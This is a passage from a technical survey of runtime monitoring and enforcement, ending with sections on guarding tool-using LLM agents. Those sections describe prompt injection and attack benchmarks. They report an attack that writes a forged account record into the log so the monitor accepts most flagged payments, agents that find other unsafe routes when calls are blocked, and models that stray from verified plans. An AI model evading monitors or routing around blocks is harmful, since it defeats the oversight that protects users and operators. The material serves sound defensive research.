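With three counters, the monitor stores both records in two and uses the third to time the current delay. If requests of both kinds are open, it times the first kind. For ten kinds of request, this method uses 20 counters to monitor exactly, but 11 are enough if no two requests are ever open together. Henzinger and Saraç also prove that, for every k above 1, there is a property that k counters can monitor exactly but that is monitored less precisely with each counter removed.

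The operations a monitor can perform on its registers also matter. If the value doubles with each event in a stretch, a monitor that can add two registers can track it, but one that can only add 1 to a register cannot.

*Discounted sums*, in which recent events count for more than distant ones, involve a different trade-off. According to *Monitoring Discounted Sum Properties* (2026), a monitor needs unlimited memory to be both exact and sound, but if errors up to a fixed tolerance are allowed, there are tight bounds on the memory it needs.

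Yes-or-no requirements are the special case of this framework with only two possible values. If the monitor may revise its answer, the number of revisions measures how difficult the requirement is. For R3 (no leak, and the task is eventually closed), a monitor can output "no" until the task closes, "yes" after that, and "no" permanently if a leak occurs. It changes its output at most twice and always ends with the right answer. Henzinger and Saraç prove that the obligations are exactly the requirements for which some monitor always ends with the right answer after a limited number of changes. For R4, a monitor can output "yes" whenever no request is open, and the run meets R4 exactly when the monitor outputs "yes" infinitely often. Response properties are exactly those for which such a rule exists.

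### Safety and liveness for numbers

A monitor for a numerical requirement can still refute claims of the form "the value of this run is at least v". Boker, Henzinger and colleagues (2023), in *Safety and Liveness of Quantitative Properties and Automata*, study *quantitative safety*, which requires that every false claim of this form be refuted by some finite prefix of the run. The shortest reply delay is an example. If it is less than 5, some reply comes after fewer than 5 events, which refutes the claim that the shortest delay is at least 5.

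The longest delay is *co-safe*, which means that for each false claim that the value is at most v, some finite prefix of the trace refutes it. Its estimates can therefore approach the true value from below. Henzinger and Saraç had already proved that a property is co-safe if and only if some monitor can compute its value exactly on every trace with outputs that never decrease.

A quantitative property is *live* if, for every run whose value is below the maximum, there is some false claim that the value is at least v that no prefix of the run refutes. The average delay is live because, after any prefix, the agent could stop replying and the average could grow without bound.

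Boker and colleagues show that every quantitative property is the minimum of a safe one and a live one, which generalises Alpern and Schneider's theorem. Suppose an operator scores each run by the long-run share of events that are replies, but gives it 0 if a leak ever occurs. This score is the minimum of a safe part, which is 1 if no leak occurs and 0 otherwise, and a live part, which is the share of replies. A monitor can settle only the safe part, as with R6.

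### Degrees of violation

Robust LTL, which Tabuada and Neider introduced, distinguishes minor violations from major ones without using numbers on a continuous scale. For a requirement that a condition always holds, it asks four questions, each easier to satisfy than the one before. Mascle, Neider and colleagues, in *From LTL to rLTL Monitoring*, build monitors that answer each question with "yes", "no" or "?". Their example is a drone that should fly stably throughout its mission:

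| Observed so far | Always stable? | Always stable from some point on? | Stable infinitely often? | Stable at least once? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | ? | ? | ? | ? |
| stable only | ? | ? | ? | yes |
| unstable only | no | ? | ? | ? |
| both | no | ? | ? | yes |

An ordinary monitor would report only a violation after a shaky take-off. The robust monitor also shows that the drone has since flown stably. Every "yes" or "no" is final, so the output can change at most four times during a run. The construction is doubly exponential in the length of the formula, as it is for LTL.

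The graded answers also help with requirements that depend on an assumption. Consider "if the mail server is always up, the agent is always responsive". In LTL, a single outage satisfies this requirement, whatever the agent does afterwards. In robust LTL, if the server is up from some point on, full satisfaction requires the agent to be responsive from some point on too.

Mascle and colleagues repeated the experiment of Bauer and colleagues on the 97 specification patterns. They report that about 44 per cent of the formulas are not monitorable in LTL, but that all are monitorable in robust LTL.

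R4 shows how little such a pass can mean. Robust LTL replaces it with these four questions:

1. Does every request get a reply?
2. Does every request from some point on get a reply?
3. Are there infinitely many steps that do not leave a new request unanswered?
4. Is there at least one such step?

A monitor can never settle the first three, or R4 in LTL, because after any prefix the agent could receive only requests or send only replies. The fourth gets a "yes" as soon as any event other than a request occurs. Response requirements like R4 are common in the benchmark, so if all the formulas pass, one settled answer must be enough to pass. For R4, an operator can't learn from that answer whether the agent is neglecting its requests.

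## Preventing violations instead of detecting them

A monitor for R1 (no payment before an approval) reports an unapproved payment when the agent makes it, and by then the money may be gone. If the agent's events pass through a program before they take effect, that program can hold the payment back. In *runtime enforcement*, a mechanism placed between the system and the outside world changes the run to meet the requirement. *Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement* (Cassar, 2018) distinguishes this from runtime adaptation, in which a monitor may let the violation happen and then tries to limit its effects.

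### Soundness and transparency

Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, call the sequence of events that the system tries to perform the input, and the sequence that the outside world observes the output. A mechanism enforces a requirement effectively if it meets two conditions on every input:

- *Soundness*: the output meets the requirement.
- *Transparency*: if the input already meets the requirement, the output is equivalent to it. In the strictest version, used below, the two are equal.

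Without the second condition, a mechanism could enforce "no leak" by blocking everything the agent does.

Transparency doesn't limit what happens to a run that breaks the requirement. If the agent tries q p a p, a mechanism for R1 may cut the run off after q or drop only the first payment and output q a p, and both outputs are sound.

Since a mechanism can stop a run early, each requirement must also be defined for finite runs. As before, stopping with the task open violates R2 (the task is eventually closed), and stopping with a request unanswered violates R4 (every request is eventually answered).

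### Stopping the run

The simplest mechanism terminates the system just before a violation. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* models it as a *security automaton*, which reads each event before it takes effect and halts the system if the automaton has no transition for that event. The paper shows that such mechanisms can enforce only safety properties. The mechanism cannot let a non-compliant prefix through and rely on later events to repair it, because the system might stop there. So every prefix of a compliant run must itself be compliant. The mechanism must also reject a violating run after finitely many events, and these two conditions together amount to safety.

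Ligatti and colleagues show that halting mechanisms enforce, with strict transparency, exactly those safety properties that the empty run satisfies and that a program can check on every finite run. "The first event is an approval" is a safety property on infinite traces, but the empty run violates it, so halting the agent before a wrong first event still leaves a violation.

Of the six requirements, only R1 qualifies. Running several halting mechanisms in tandem enforces all of their requirements, but according to *Runtime Enforcement of Programmable Logic Controllers* (2021), this kind of composition fails for regular properties in general. For example, a mechanism that inserts missing replies is useless if the next mechanism removes every unapproved reply.

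### Holding events back

An *edit automaton* can suppress any event the system attempts or first insert another. It lets an event through by inserting a copy and suppressing the original, and it can also halt the system by suppressing everything from then on.

This allows the mechanism to buffer events, holding them back while the run so far is not compliant and releasing them all in order once it is. On the input q o r q o o …, a buffering mechanism for R4 outputs nothing until the reply r, then releases q o r, and holds everything after that unless another reply comes.

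Ligatti and colleagues prove that buffering enforces every *renewal property* that the empty run satisfies and that a program can check on finite runs. An infinite run satisfies a renewal property exactly when infinitely many of its prefixes do. If a run satisfies the property, the mechanism can therefore empty its buffer infinitely often, so it eventually outputs every event. If an infinite run violates the property, it has a last prefix that satisfies it, and the mechanism outputs nothing beyond that prefix.

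R4 is a renewal property because a run meets it exactly when infinitely many prefixes leave no request open. R2 becomes enforceable if it exempts an agent that does nothing. The mechanism then holds all the agent's actions until the task closes.

Suppose each of two customers must get their own reply, and the run is q₁ q₂ followed by r₁ q₁ r₂ q₂ repeated forever. Every request gets its reply, but at least one is always open, so no nonempty prefix is compliant and a buffering mechanism would never release anything. Ligatti and colleagues make this point about programs that open and close resources. With two or more resources, "every resource opened is eventually closed" is a response property if only infinite runs are considered, but it is not a renewal property here because stopping with a resource open counts as a violation.

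### The limit in the hierarchy

Falcone, Fernandez and Mounier (2011), in *What can you Verify and Enforce at Runtime?*, which also contains their disputed definition of monitorability, place the limit of enforcement at the response class of the safety–progress hierarchy. They extend the classes to finite runs, using the same condition on prefixes for finite and infinite runs. An infinite run then has a response property if infinitely many of its prefixes satisfy that condition, which closely matches the definition of renewal. Safety, co-safety and obligation properties are all response properties. Their earlier paper, *Enforcement Monitoring wrt. the Safety-Progress Classification of Properties*, shows how to generate an enforcement mechanism from an automaton for a safety, guarantee or response property.

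The exact limit for edit automata is slightly wider, because if only one compliant continuation remains and a program can compute it, the automaton can stop reading its input and produce that continuation itself.

The persistence property "replies eventually stop" is an example of a requirement beyond the limit. Suppose the mechanism holds back a reply. If the agent then emits o forever, the run is compliant, so transparency requires the mechanism to release the reply at some point. An agent that waits for each release and then sends another reply gets infinitely many replies through, so the output violates the requirement.

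The same argument shows that "replies eventually stop, or the task is closed at some point" cannot be enforced if the agent never closes its task. Yet this requirement is monitorable in the classical sense. R4 and R5 ("the first event is an approval, or replies recur forever") are not, but buffering can enforce both. Monitorability and enforceability therefore don't imply each other, even if the mechanism can hold back every event.

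### Events that a mechanism can only observe

Most enforcement mechanisms can't prevent every event. Schneider gives the example of a rule that nobody may be denied a resource for more than a fixed number of seconds. This is a safety property, but no halting mechanism can enforce it, because time keeps passing after the system halts. If the limit is a number of execution steps instead, a halting mechanism can enforce it, because halting also stops the count.

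Basin, Jugé and colleagues, in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, build this into the theory by dividing events into *controllable* ones, which a halting mechanism can prevent, and *only observable* ones, which it cannot. They compare two requirements in which clock ticks and failures are only observable:

- After a failure, nobody may log in for at least three time units. The mechanism can enforce this by preventing logins until enough ticks have passed.
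- Every request must lead to a delivery within three time units. The mechanism cannot enforce this. After a request and three ticks, a delivery could still come, so the mechanism must not intervene. The fourth tick completes the violation, and the mechanism can't prevent it.

Basin and colleagues generalise safety accordingly, requiring every violating run to have a prefix that ends in a controllable event and that no continuation can repair. The second example fails this definition because its last controllable event is the request, after which a delivery could still repair the run. Basin and colleagues prove that a requirement can be enforced by halting the system if and only if it is safe in this sense, the empty run meets it, and a program can recognise the prefixes of compliant runs.

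Deciding enforceability by halting is PSPACE-complete for LTL and for finite automata, EXPSPACE-complete for LTL with time limits, and undecidable for pushdown automata, which are finite automata with a stack. The exact complexity of deciding classical monitorability for LTL is still open.

### The six requirements again

For the office agent, requests and approvals come from other people, so the mechanism can only observe them. Suppose it can block payments and insert replies and task closures, but detects a leak only after it has happened. The last column of the table assumes such a mechanism. The two columns before it assume that every event passes through the mechanism first.

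| | Classical monitorability | Halting | Buffering any event | Realistic mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | passes | yes | yes | yes, by blocking payments |
| R2 | passes | no | yes | sound only, by inserting s |
| R3 | passes | no | yes | no |
| R4 | fails | no | yes | sound only, by inserting r |
| R5 | fails | no | yes | sound only, by inserting r repeatedly |
| R6 | passes | no | yes | no |
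| "No leak" | passes | yes | yes | no |

The buffering column assumes that the empty run is compliant and that a run that relies on the second half of R5 must end with a reply.

A monitor for "no leak" detects every violation, but this mechanism can't prevent any. If secrets could leave only through a gateway that the mechanism controls, it could enforce the requirement by blocking leaks. Enforcing R3 (no leak, and the task is eventually closed) and R6 (R4 with the ban on leaks) depends on the same gateway.

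The reverse is true of R4, since no monitor can reach a verdict but a mechanism can insert the missing reply. However, it cannot do so transparently if it has to let requests through at once. Suppose the agent receives a request and then emits o indefinitely. The mechanism must eventually insert a reply, say after 1,000 events. If the agent would have replied by itself after 1,001, the run would have been compliant and the mechanism has changed it. In *Towards an Enforceable GDPR Specification*, Hublet et al. (2024) call a policy *enforceable* if some mechanism always ensures compliance, and *transparently enforceable* if that mechanism also intervenes only when the policy would otherwise be violated.

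A deadline solves this problem. To enforce "every request is answered within 5 time units", the mechanism can wait until the last moment and insert a reply only if none has come. It changes only runs that would have missed the deadline. It also enforces R4, because every run that meets the deadline also meets R4.

### Enforcing what a system can do

A monitor for a branching-time requirement may miss a forbidden option that the system never takes. Enforcement makes the system and its enforcement mechanism together meet the requirement, including on possible runs that never happen.

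Aceto, Cassar and colleagues (2022), in *Bidirectional Runtime Enforcement of First-Order Branching-Time Properties*, study this for sHML, the fragment of Hennessy–Milner logic whose violations a monitor can detect. They prove that *disabling* mechanisms alone can enforce every sHML formula that some system satisfies. These mechanisms only remove options. A program generates the mechanism from the formula, which keeps the requirement separate from the means of enforcing it. Edit automata lack this separation, as *On Runtime Enforcement via Suppressions* (2018) points out.

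The systems exchange messages with an environment. The mechanism disables an output by discarding it, and an input by hiding the port on which the message would arrive. Hiding the port may leave the system waiting forever, so the mechanism can supply a default message to unblock it. The system can't choose the contents of an incoming message, so the formulas are not allowed to restrict those contents.

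In one example, a server must answer each request once and then log it, and must not accept a second request on the same port before it has answered the first. One faulty server sometimes answers twice, and the mechanism can correct this by discarding the extra answer. Another accepts two requests in a row at start-up, so the mechanism has to close the port after the first request.

Soundness and transparency allow many ways of treating a faulty system, so Aceto and colleagues also propose a measure of how intrusive a mechanism is and use it to look for the least intrusive one.

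### Policies with data and deadlines

To enforce the stricter R1, which forbids payment to any account that nobody approved earlier, a mechanism only needs to remember approved accounts and block payments to all others. Requirements about the future are harder to enforce, because the mechanism may have to act when the system does nothing.

*Real-time Policy Enforcement with Metric First-Order Temporal Logic* (2022) considers mechanisms that can both cause and suppress events. It shows that a policy in a large safety fragment of the logic is enforceable exactly when it is equivalent to a policy in a simpler fragment, whose formulas a tool can recognise by their form.

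These mechanisms only react to events. *Proactive Real-Time First-Order Enforcement*, by Hublet, Lima and colleagues, lets the mechanism also act on its own just before each tick of the clock. Its example comes from European data protection law. If a user asks for some data to be deleted, the system must delete it within 30 days. If the data is still there just before the deadline, the mechanism causes the deletion. Each event is causable, suppressable or only observable. In this example, using data is suppressable, deleting it is causable, and a user's consent is only observable.

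A set of rules determines from the formula whether the mechanism can enforce it. The mechanism must be able to cause both parts of "φ and ψ" to make it true, but only needs to be able to suppress one of them to make it false. "Eventually" is causable only if it has a finite time limit, so the fragment excludes R4 as written but includes R4 with a deadline if the mechanism can cause replies. The algorithm is sound for the whole fragment and transparent for part of it.

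The mechanism also has to be fast enough. The time between ticks must exceed the worst-case total of the system's processing time, the mechanism's delay and the time to send two messages between them. With 20 milliseconds for the system, 50 for the mechanism and 10 per message, ticks must be more than 90 milliseconds apart.

The tool, WhyEnf, enforced all the monitorable policies from an earlier case study of data protection rules, with modest overhead. Its successor, EnfGuard, adds functions and aggregations such as sums. *Scaling Up Proactive Enforcement* (2025) describes EnfGuard and its tests on six sets of real and synthetic policies and logs.

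### What enforcement costs

Buffering delays the system's actions, which is a problem when the system needs an action's effect before it can continue. Ligatti and colleagues give the example of an email: a mechanism cannot pretend to send it and wait for the reply before deciding whether to send it, because the reply depends on the email having gone out. For R2, the agent might need an approval before it can close its task. If the mechanism holds back the request for approval, the approval never comes, the task never closes, and the mechanism never releases the agent's actions, even though the agent would have complied without it.

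Holding back an action is also unsafe if its effect depends on when it happens. A payment released a week late may incur a penalty, even though the sequence of events is unchanged.

Inserted events can satisfy a formula without serving its purpose. An automatic "we have received your message" counts as a reply under R4, but the customer still has no answer. For R2, the mechanism can mark the task as closed when the work is only half done. It could even enforce R1 by inserting an approval before each payment, if the engineer let it create approvals. Insertion works better when the required action is a deletion, because the mechanism can carry it out in full.

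Halting a run can leave it in a worse state than the violation would have. In one of Schneider's examples, once a customer has paid, the only thing the seller is allowed to do is deliver the service. A halting mechanism can enforce this rule but can't guarantee delivery, so the run may end with the customer having paid for nothing. Similarly, if an agent pays a supplier and is stopped before it records the payment, someone else may pay the invoice again.

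All these mechanisms also rely on a correct link between the events in the formula and what the system does. *Instrumenting Runtime Enforcement*, by Hublet, Basin and colleagues, describes this link as the developers' responsibility. Schneider warns that a program may have many ways to send a message, some well hidden, and that developers must find them all. If they overlook one, a monitor can miss a violation. An enforcement mechanism would also let the violation take effect, and the operator may have dropped other precautions because they believed it could not happen.

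## Non-monitorable requirements on AI agents

In the agents that companies now deploy, a language model acts by calling *tools*, functions that send an email, move money or edit a file. The log of these calls is the trace, and a program between the model and its tools can monitor the calls or block them. Several groups built such programs in 2026. Some of the rules they wanted to check have the same form as R4 (every request is eventually answered), so no monitor can determine whether they hold.

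### What people require of agents

*SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) turns the written policies of three agent benchmarks into 98 formulas. Many require a check before an action. For example, an airline agent must confirm that the passenger has not yet flown before cancelling a reservation. Others require a follow-up, such as reading a file back after writing it.

*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) gives seven rules for an agent that handles security alerts. The agent may isolate a compromised computer from the network, usually after opening an incident ticket and getting approval. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) gives the example that every valid invoice must eventually be paid.

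| Rule | Formula | Type | Classical test |
|---|---|---|---|
| No risky action before an approval | ¬act W approve | safety | passes |
| No isolation directly after a scan | G(scan → X ¬isolate) | safety | passes |
| Confirm the computer before isolating it | ¬isolate U confirm | co-safety | passes |
| The computer is eventually isolated | F isolate | co-safety | passes |
| Read every file back after writing it | G(write → F read) | response | fails |
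| Every ticket is later resolved or escalated | G(create → F(resolve ∨ escalate)) | response | fails |
| Every valid invoice is eventually paid | G(invoice → F pay) | response | fails |

Nikolaou and colleagues write the third rule with U, so a plan that never confirms a computer breaks the rule even if the plan never isolates one.

Whether the ticket rule is monitorable depends even more on its wording. Nikolaou and colleagues describe it in words as requiring the agent to resolve or escalate the ticket before finishing. If finishing is an event d in the log, the requirement becomes ¬d W (resolve ∨ escalate), which has the same form as R1 (no payment before an approval) and is monitorable. An agent that leaves the ticket open and keeps working forever violates the formula in the table but not this one.

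### Changing R4 to get a verdict

An engineer can get a verdict by replacing R4 with a similar requirement. The table compares three replacements on four runs. Each run has a single request, which arrives as event 1. In the last two rows, the log also records when a run ends.

| | A: reply at 8, ends at 10 | B: no reply, ends at 10 | C: no reply, never ends | D: reply at 60, ends at 61 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
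| Does the run meet R4? | yes | no | no | yes |
| Monitor for R4 | no verdict | no verdict | no verdict | no verdict |
| Reply within 5 events | violated at 6 | violated at 6 | violated at 6 | violated at 6 |
| Judge at the end | satisfied at 10 | violated at 10 | no verdict | satisfied at 61 |
| Stop after 50 events | satisfied at 10 | violated at 10 | violated at 50 | violated at 50 |

With a deadline, the monitor catches every neglected request, but someone has to choose how long the deadline is. An alarm means only that a reply is late, so runs A and D count as violations even though both answer the request.

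A supervising process can let the monitor judge a completed run by adding the event d to the log when the run ends. The monitor then outputs "violated" if a request is open and "satisfied" otherwise. These verdicts agree with R4, but run C never gets one. The engineer can count endless runs as compliant, which makes the requirement a safety property, or as violations, which makes it a co-safety property, without changing the monitor.

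The verdict at the end comes too late for a customer who needed the reply earlier. If the agent itself announces that it has finished, a mechanism can block the announcement while a request is open and send the agent back to work.

If the supervisor stops every run after at most 50 events, every requirement becomes completely monitorable, because no run can stay undecided. The monitor for R4 then has to count events and remember whether a request is open, which takes 101 states instead of one.

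If the agent doesn't finish before the 50-event cap, that monitor can't reach a verdict until event 50, because the last event could be a reply that answers every open request or a new request that goes unanswered. If each request needs its own reply, the monitor can detect a violation earlier. For example, if three requests are open after event 48, only two events remain, so at least one request will go unanswered.

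With a cap, an agent can also violate the requirement because of things it doesn't control. If a request arrives as event 50, the run is a violation whatever the agent does, so the engineer has to exempt late requests or stop accepting them some time before the cap. Run D fails only because the supervisor stopped it before the reply. If an agent works for months as a series of capped runs, a request that arrives in one run and gets its reply in the next makes the first run a violation.

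Some requirements change much more than R4 does when runs are finite. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, defines an agent's plan as a finite sequence of actions and evaluates it with a version of LTL in which G and F cover only the events that occur. In that version, GF r ("replies recur forever") means that the last event is a reply, because no later event could satisfy F r at that position. An agent that ignores 49 requests and sends one reply at the end would satisfy GF r.

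Splitting off a requirement's safety part keeps the original meaning but doesn't help with R4, whose safety part allows every trace. It helps with the ticket rule, because Nikolaou and colleagues also require that a ticket exist at every step. A monitor can check that part, but another method has to check that the agent resolves or escalates the ticket.

### Follow-ups at the end of a task

The monitor in SOTERIA checks safety rules and follow-up rules at different times. Before each tool call, it adds the proposed call to the log and evaluates the safety rules on the extended log. If the call would break a rule, the monitor blocks it and returns the reason to the model. After the tool runs, the monitor records the result and rechecks any rule that depends on it. It evaluates follow-up rules, such as a requirement to read a file back, when the task is complete. The experiments capped each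 task at 100 steps, which limited how long a follow-up rule could stay undecided.

In tests by He and colleagues, SOTERIA ran with four language models on 207 tasks in airline booking, retail, and file and document work, and no run broke a rule. The highest violation-free rate for any comparison method on any benchmark was 93 per cent.

The check at the end can't achieve this for follow-ups on its own, because when it finds that a read is missing, there is no call left to block. SOTERIA therefore has the model write a plan first and checks that every path through the plan meets all the rules by its end. During the task, it shows the model the remaining steps. Without SOTERIA, Gemini 3 Flash completed a task in two calls. It listed some experiment runs and wrote a results file, but never read the file back.

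Claude Opus 4.6 completed fewer of the 43 file and document tasks when it had to follow the rules. Without any guardrail, it completed 13, but only 5 without breaking a rule. With SOTERIA, it completed 8, all within the rules. On the airline tasks, SOTERIA instead raised the share of completed tasks from 64 to 88 per cent.

The perfect record is measured against the 98 formulas, which he and colleagues generated with a language model and checked by hand. They corrected some wrongly encoded formulas while auditing the results. The gain in completed tasks is also less certain for weaker models. In five repeated runs with GPT-5.4-mini and a smaller planning budget, SOTERIA completed 50.8 per cent of the airline tasks within the rules. AgentSpec, a runtime monitor that checks hand-written rules, completed 48 per cent, and the confidence intervals overlapped.

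### Proving the rule on the plan

If an engineer has the whole plan before the agent acts, a model checker can settle follow-up rules that a monitor can't. CaMeLoT does this for CaMeL, Google DeepMind's defence against *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in the data an agent reads. In CaMeL, a language model that reads only trusted input writes the plan as a short program in restricted Python, and an interpreter runs it. CaMeLoT converts the program into a finite-state machine and checks the rules on every path. If a path breaks a rule, CaMeLoT sends that path back to the model, which revises the plan.

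For the security agent, Nikolaou and colleagues wrote one safe plan and seven unsafe versions, each breaking one of the seven rules. One unsafe plan, for example, created a ticket and never resolved it. CaMeLoT rejected all seven, while a simplified version of CaMeL rejected one. This shows that the checker works as intended, but because the researchers designed the unsafe plans to break these rules, the test gives little evidence of how often real plans break them. In a smaller test, a language model wrote the plans in response to requests such as one to skip the approval. CaMeLoT caught the bad plan in all four cases.

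Checking the plan can also settle whether some branching-time requirements hold. One of CaMeLoT's rule forms requires that after one call, another remains possible. A monitor that observes a single run can't confirm or refute this in general, but the checker can examine every path in the plan.

The checker can reject safe plans that contain loops, because CaMeLoT represents a loop as a free choice between another round and leaving. Suppose a plan creates a ticket, loops over a list of alerts and then resolves the ticket. The real loop ends with the list, but the finite-state machine has a path that never leaves the loop, so the plan fails the ticket rule unless the checker also assumes that every loop ends. Nikolaou and colleagues accept that their treatment of loops may block some safe plans. SOTERIA avoids the problem by rejecting any plan that contains a cycle.

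Some facts are also unknown until the plan runs. Nikolaou and colleagues tried to reproduce 28 CaMeL policies, and CaMeLoT could fully check 22 of them in advance. The other six depend on facts such as who can read a shared file at that moment, so CaMeL still has to check them during the run.

A proof about the plan covers the agent's behaviour only if the agent follows the plan, and in SOTERIA the model may deviate from it. When He and colleagues switched off the runtime monitor and kept the verified plans, GPT-5.4-mini followed all the rules in 80 per cent of the airline tasks and Gemini 3 Flash in 58 per cent. With the monitor, both figures were 100 per cent. CaMeL's interpreter leaves less room for deviation because it runs the program as written, but a call in the plan can still fail.

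For R4, the proof shows only that the plan answers every request it reads. For example, an agent that empties a mailbox can have a verified plan that replies to each message, but the proof doesn't cover messages that arrive after the plan finishes.

### Blocking and its side effects

Inserting a reply at a deadline would enforce R4. However, the usual enforcement mechanism for language-model agents is to block calls, which works for approvals but can't produce a missing reply.

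Blocking can also prevent the agent from finishing its task. In a survey, Dantas and colleagues cite a study in which a mechanism blocked 94 per cent of unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5 per cent of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. They call this loss the *verifier tax* and note that the evidence comes from a single study. SOTERIA's results suggest that the loss is smaller when the model has a verified plan to return to after a block.

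### Monitors and model judges

Another approach is to give the log and the rules to a second language model and ask whether the agent complied. Alamdari and colleagues compared such judges with TRAC, in which a language model labels each step with the facts that hold, such as "invoice received", and an LTL procedure computes the verdict. After each step, the procedure rewrites the formula into what the rest of the run must satisfy. For instance, G¬e stays the same until a leak occurs and then becomes false.

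The logs came from agents that delivered packages, cooked meals and carried out science experiments in simulated environments. TRAC with a small labelling model matched or beat the strongest judge models, which cost far more to run. Giving the judges the correct labels did not reliably help, so they seem to have made mistakes about the order of events as well as in recognising them.

The comparison somewhat favours TRAC, because Alamdari and colleagues defined the right answers as TRAC's own output with perfect labels. A judge that read a rule differently from the formula would have lost points. Their second experiment avoids this problem. It asked models whether event B ever followed event A in an artificial log, with gaps of 1 to 1,000 steps. Smaller models began to make mistakes at gaps of about 10 steps and fell to nearly chance level. The strongest models handled this rule, but with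 a more complex rule they also got worse as the gap grew.

TRAC uses the three-valued verdicts of Bauer and colleagues, so it never reaches a conclusive verdict on the invoice rule. A model judge could flag an invoice that looks forgotten, although that would be a guess about the future.

Alamdari and colleagues also built a version that predicts violations. At each step, it samples several possible continuations from the model and counts how many lead to a violation within the next three steps. If the share is too high, the system intervenes in one of three ways:

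- It samples five outputs and chooses the one with the fewest predicted violations.
- It adds the part of the rule that the agent still has to satisfy to the prompt.
- It replaces the output with one from a copy of the model whose only instruction is to follow the rules.

For every combination of model and environment, at least one of these reduced violations, and the agents' task performance did not fall significantly. This method can't help with R4 as written, because no finite continuation violates R4 and the predicted risk is therefore always zero. If R4 is given a deadline, the method can warn the agent once the deadline is at most three steps away.

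ProbGuard, which He and colleagues mention as related work, predicts violations with a Markov chain learned from data. Such a chain could in principle also estimate the probability that a request is never answered, but the estimate would be only as accurate as the chain.

### Logs that lack approvals

A rule that is monitorable in theory can still be useless on the available logs. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) ran the monitoring tool MonPoly on recorded runs from AgentDojo and STAC, two benchmarks of attacks on agents. Each of their five rules required approval before a type of risky action, such as deleting data, making a payment or sending information out.

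| Recorded runs | Runs flagged |
|---|---|
| AgentDojo, successful attacks on GPT-4o | 1,354 of 1,931 (70.1%) |
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o runs without an attack | 36 of 123 (29.3%) |
| STAC, attack chains | 347 of 483 (71.8%) |

None of the 6,899 AgentDojo runs contains an approval. On these logs, the rule "no payment before an approval" is therefore equivalent to "no payment", and a list of risky tool names would give the same verdicts. The effect is worst in the banking tasks, where the rules flagged 97.4 per cent of successful attacks but also 79.2 per cent of harmless runs.

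The approvals are missing because each AgentDojo run has only one user message, at the start, so the user never gets a chance to approve anything. In STAC the user can send several messages, but only 3 of the 483 chains contain an approval before the harmful step. In τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, 52.5 per cent of the 1,980 recorded runs contain the user's permission before the agent changes any data, but there are no attacks, so it can't show how many attacks the rules would detect.

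AgentDojo and STAC also have no timestamps, so a monitor can't check a five-minute deadline on them. Kekatos and colleagues propose that future benchmarks record twelve fields for each event, including the time, an identifier for the approval, and the state before and after the action.

Rules that use data already in the logs did better. One of them flags a payment only if the recipient has never appeared as a payer or payee in the account records. Compared with flagging every unapproved payment, this rule reduced false alarms in the banking tasks from 44 to 24 per cent of harmless runs, of which there were only 25, but it also reduced detection from 79.2 to 70 per cent.

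An attacker can defeat this rule by writing to the log. Kekatos and colleagues added a single line, formatted like an account record, that named the attacker's account. The monitor then accepted 94 per cent of the payments it had flagged before. When they changed the rule to trust only values returned by a lookup the agent itself had made, the trick never worked, and the rule still detected as many attacks as before. An attacker who controls the tool that answers the lookup could still get around the revised rule.

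### Errors in the labels

All these monitors need a labeller that turns tool calls and text into events. A labelling error has the same effect as a channel that alters events. If the labeller misses an approval, R1's monitor may report a false violation. If it mistakes an ordinary message for an approval, the monitor accepts every later payment.

The chance of at least one error grows with the length of a run. Suppose a labeller wrongly reports a leak on one harmless event in 1,000, independently each time. A monitor for "no leak" would have a 63 per cent chance of a false alarm within the first 1,000 events. Alamdari and colleagues prove that TRAC's verdicts are correct, provided that the labeller makes no mistakes and misses nothing. They also offer a version that resets after each violation, so that one error doesn't end the monitoring.

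Kekatos and colleagues label events by matching keywords in tool names. On 54 names that they also labelled by hand, 90 per cent of the keyword labels were correct, and the keywords found 84 per cent of the correct labels. An earlier keyword list treated "ack" as a sign of approval, so it also matched unrelated tools for the messaging service Slack. This and a similar error lowered the detection rate on AgentDojo from 70.1 to 61.6 per cent.

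The formula may also be wrong. Dantas and colleagues report that when language models translated ordinary language into PDDL, a formal language for planning problems, only 24.8 to 34.2 per cent of the translations on one benchmark had the right meaning.

### What a silent monitor shows

If a monitor for a safety rule reports nothing, the log so far contains no violation, provided that the labels and the formula are correct. We can't draw this or any other conclusion when a monitor for R4 reports nothing.

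In the AgentDojo results, where the rules and logs were imperfect, the absence of an alarm was evidence that an attack had failed, but not proof. MonPoly raised no alarm on 4,388 of the 6,680 runs in which GPT-4o was under attack. The attack had succeeded in 577 of these 4,388 runs, or 13 per cent, compared with 29 per cent of all attacked runs.

The absence of a flag is weaker evidence of safety when the harm lies in what the agent writes. On R-Judge, a benchmark of agent records that people have labelled safe or unsafe, the same five rules flagged only 23.6 per cent of the unsafe records and 16.3 per cent of the safe ones. Many of the unsafe records involve bad advice, misinformation or a breach of privacy, where the sequence of tool calls looks normal.
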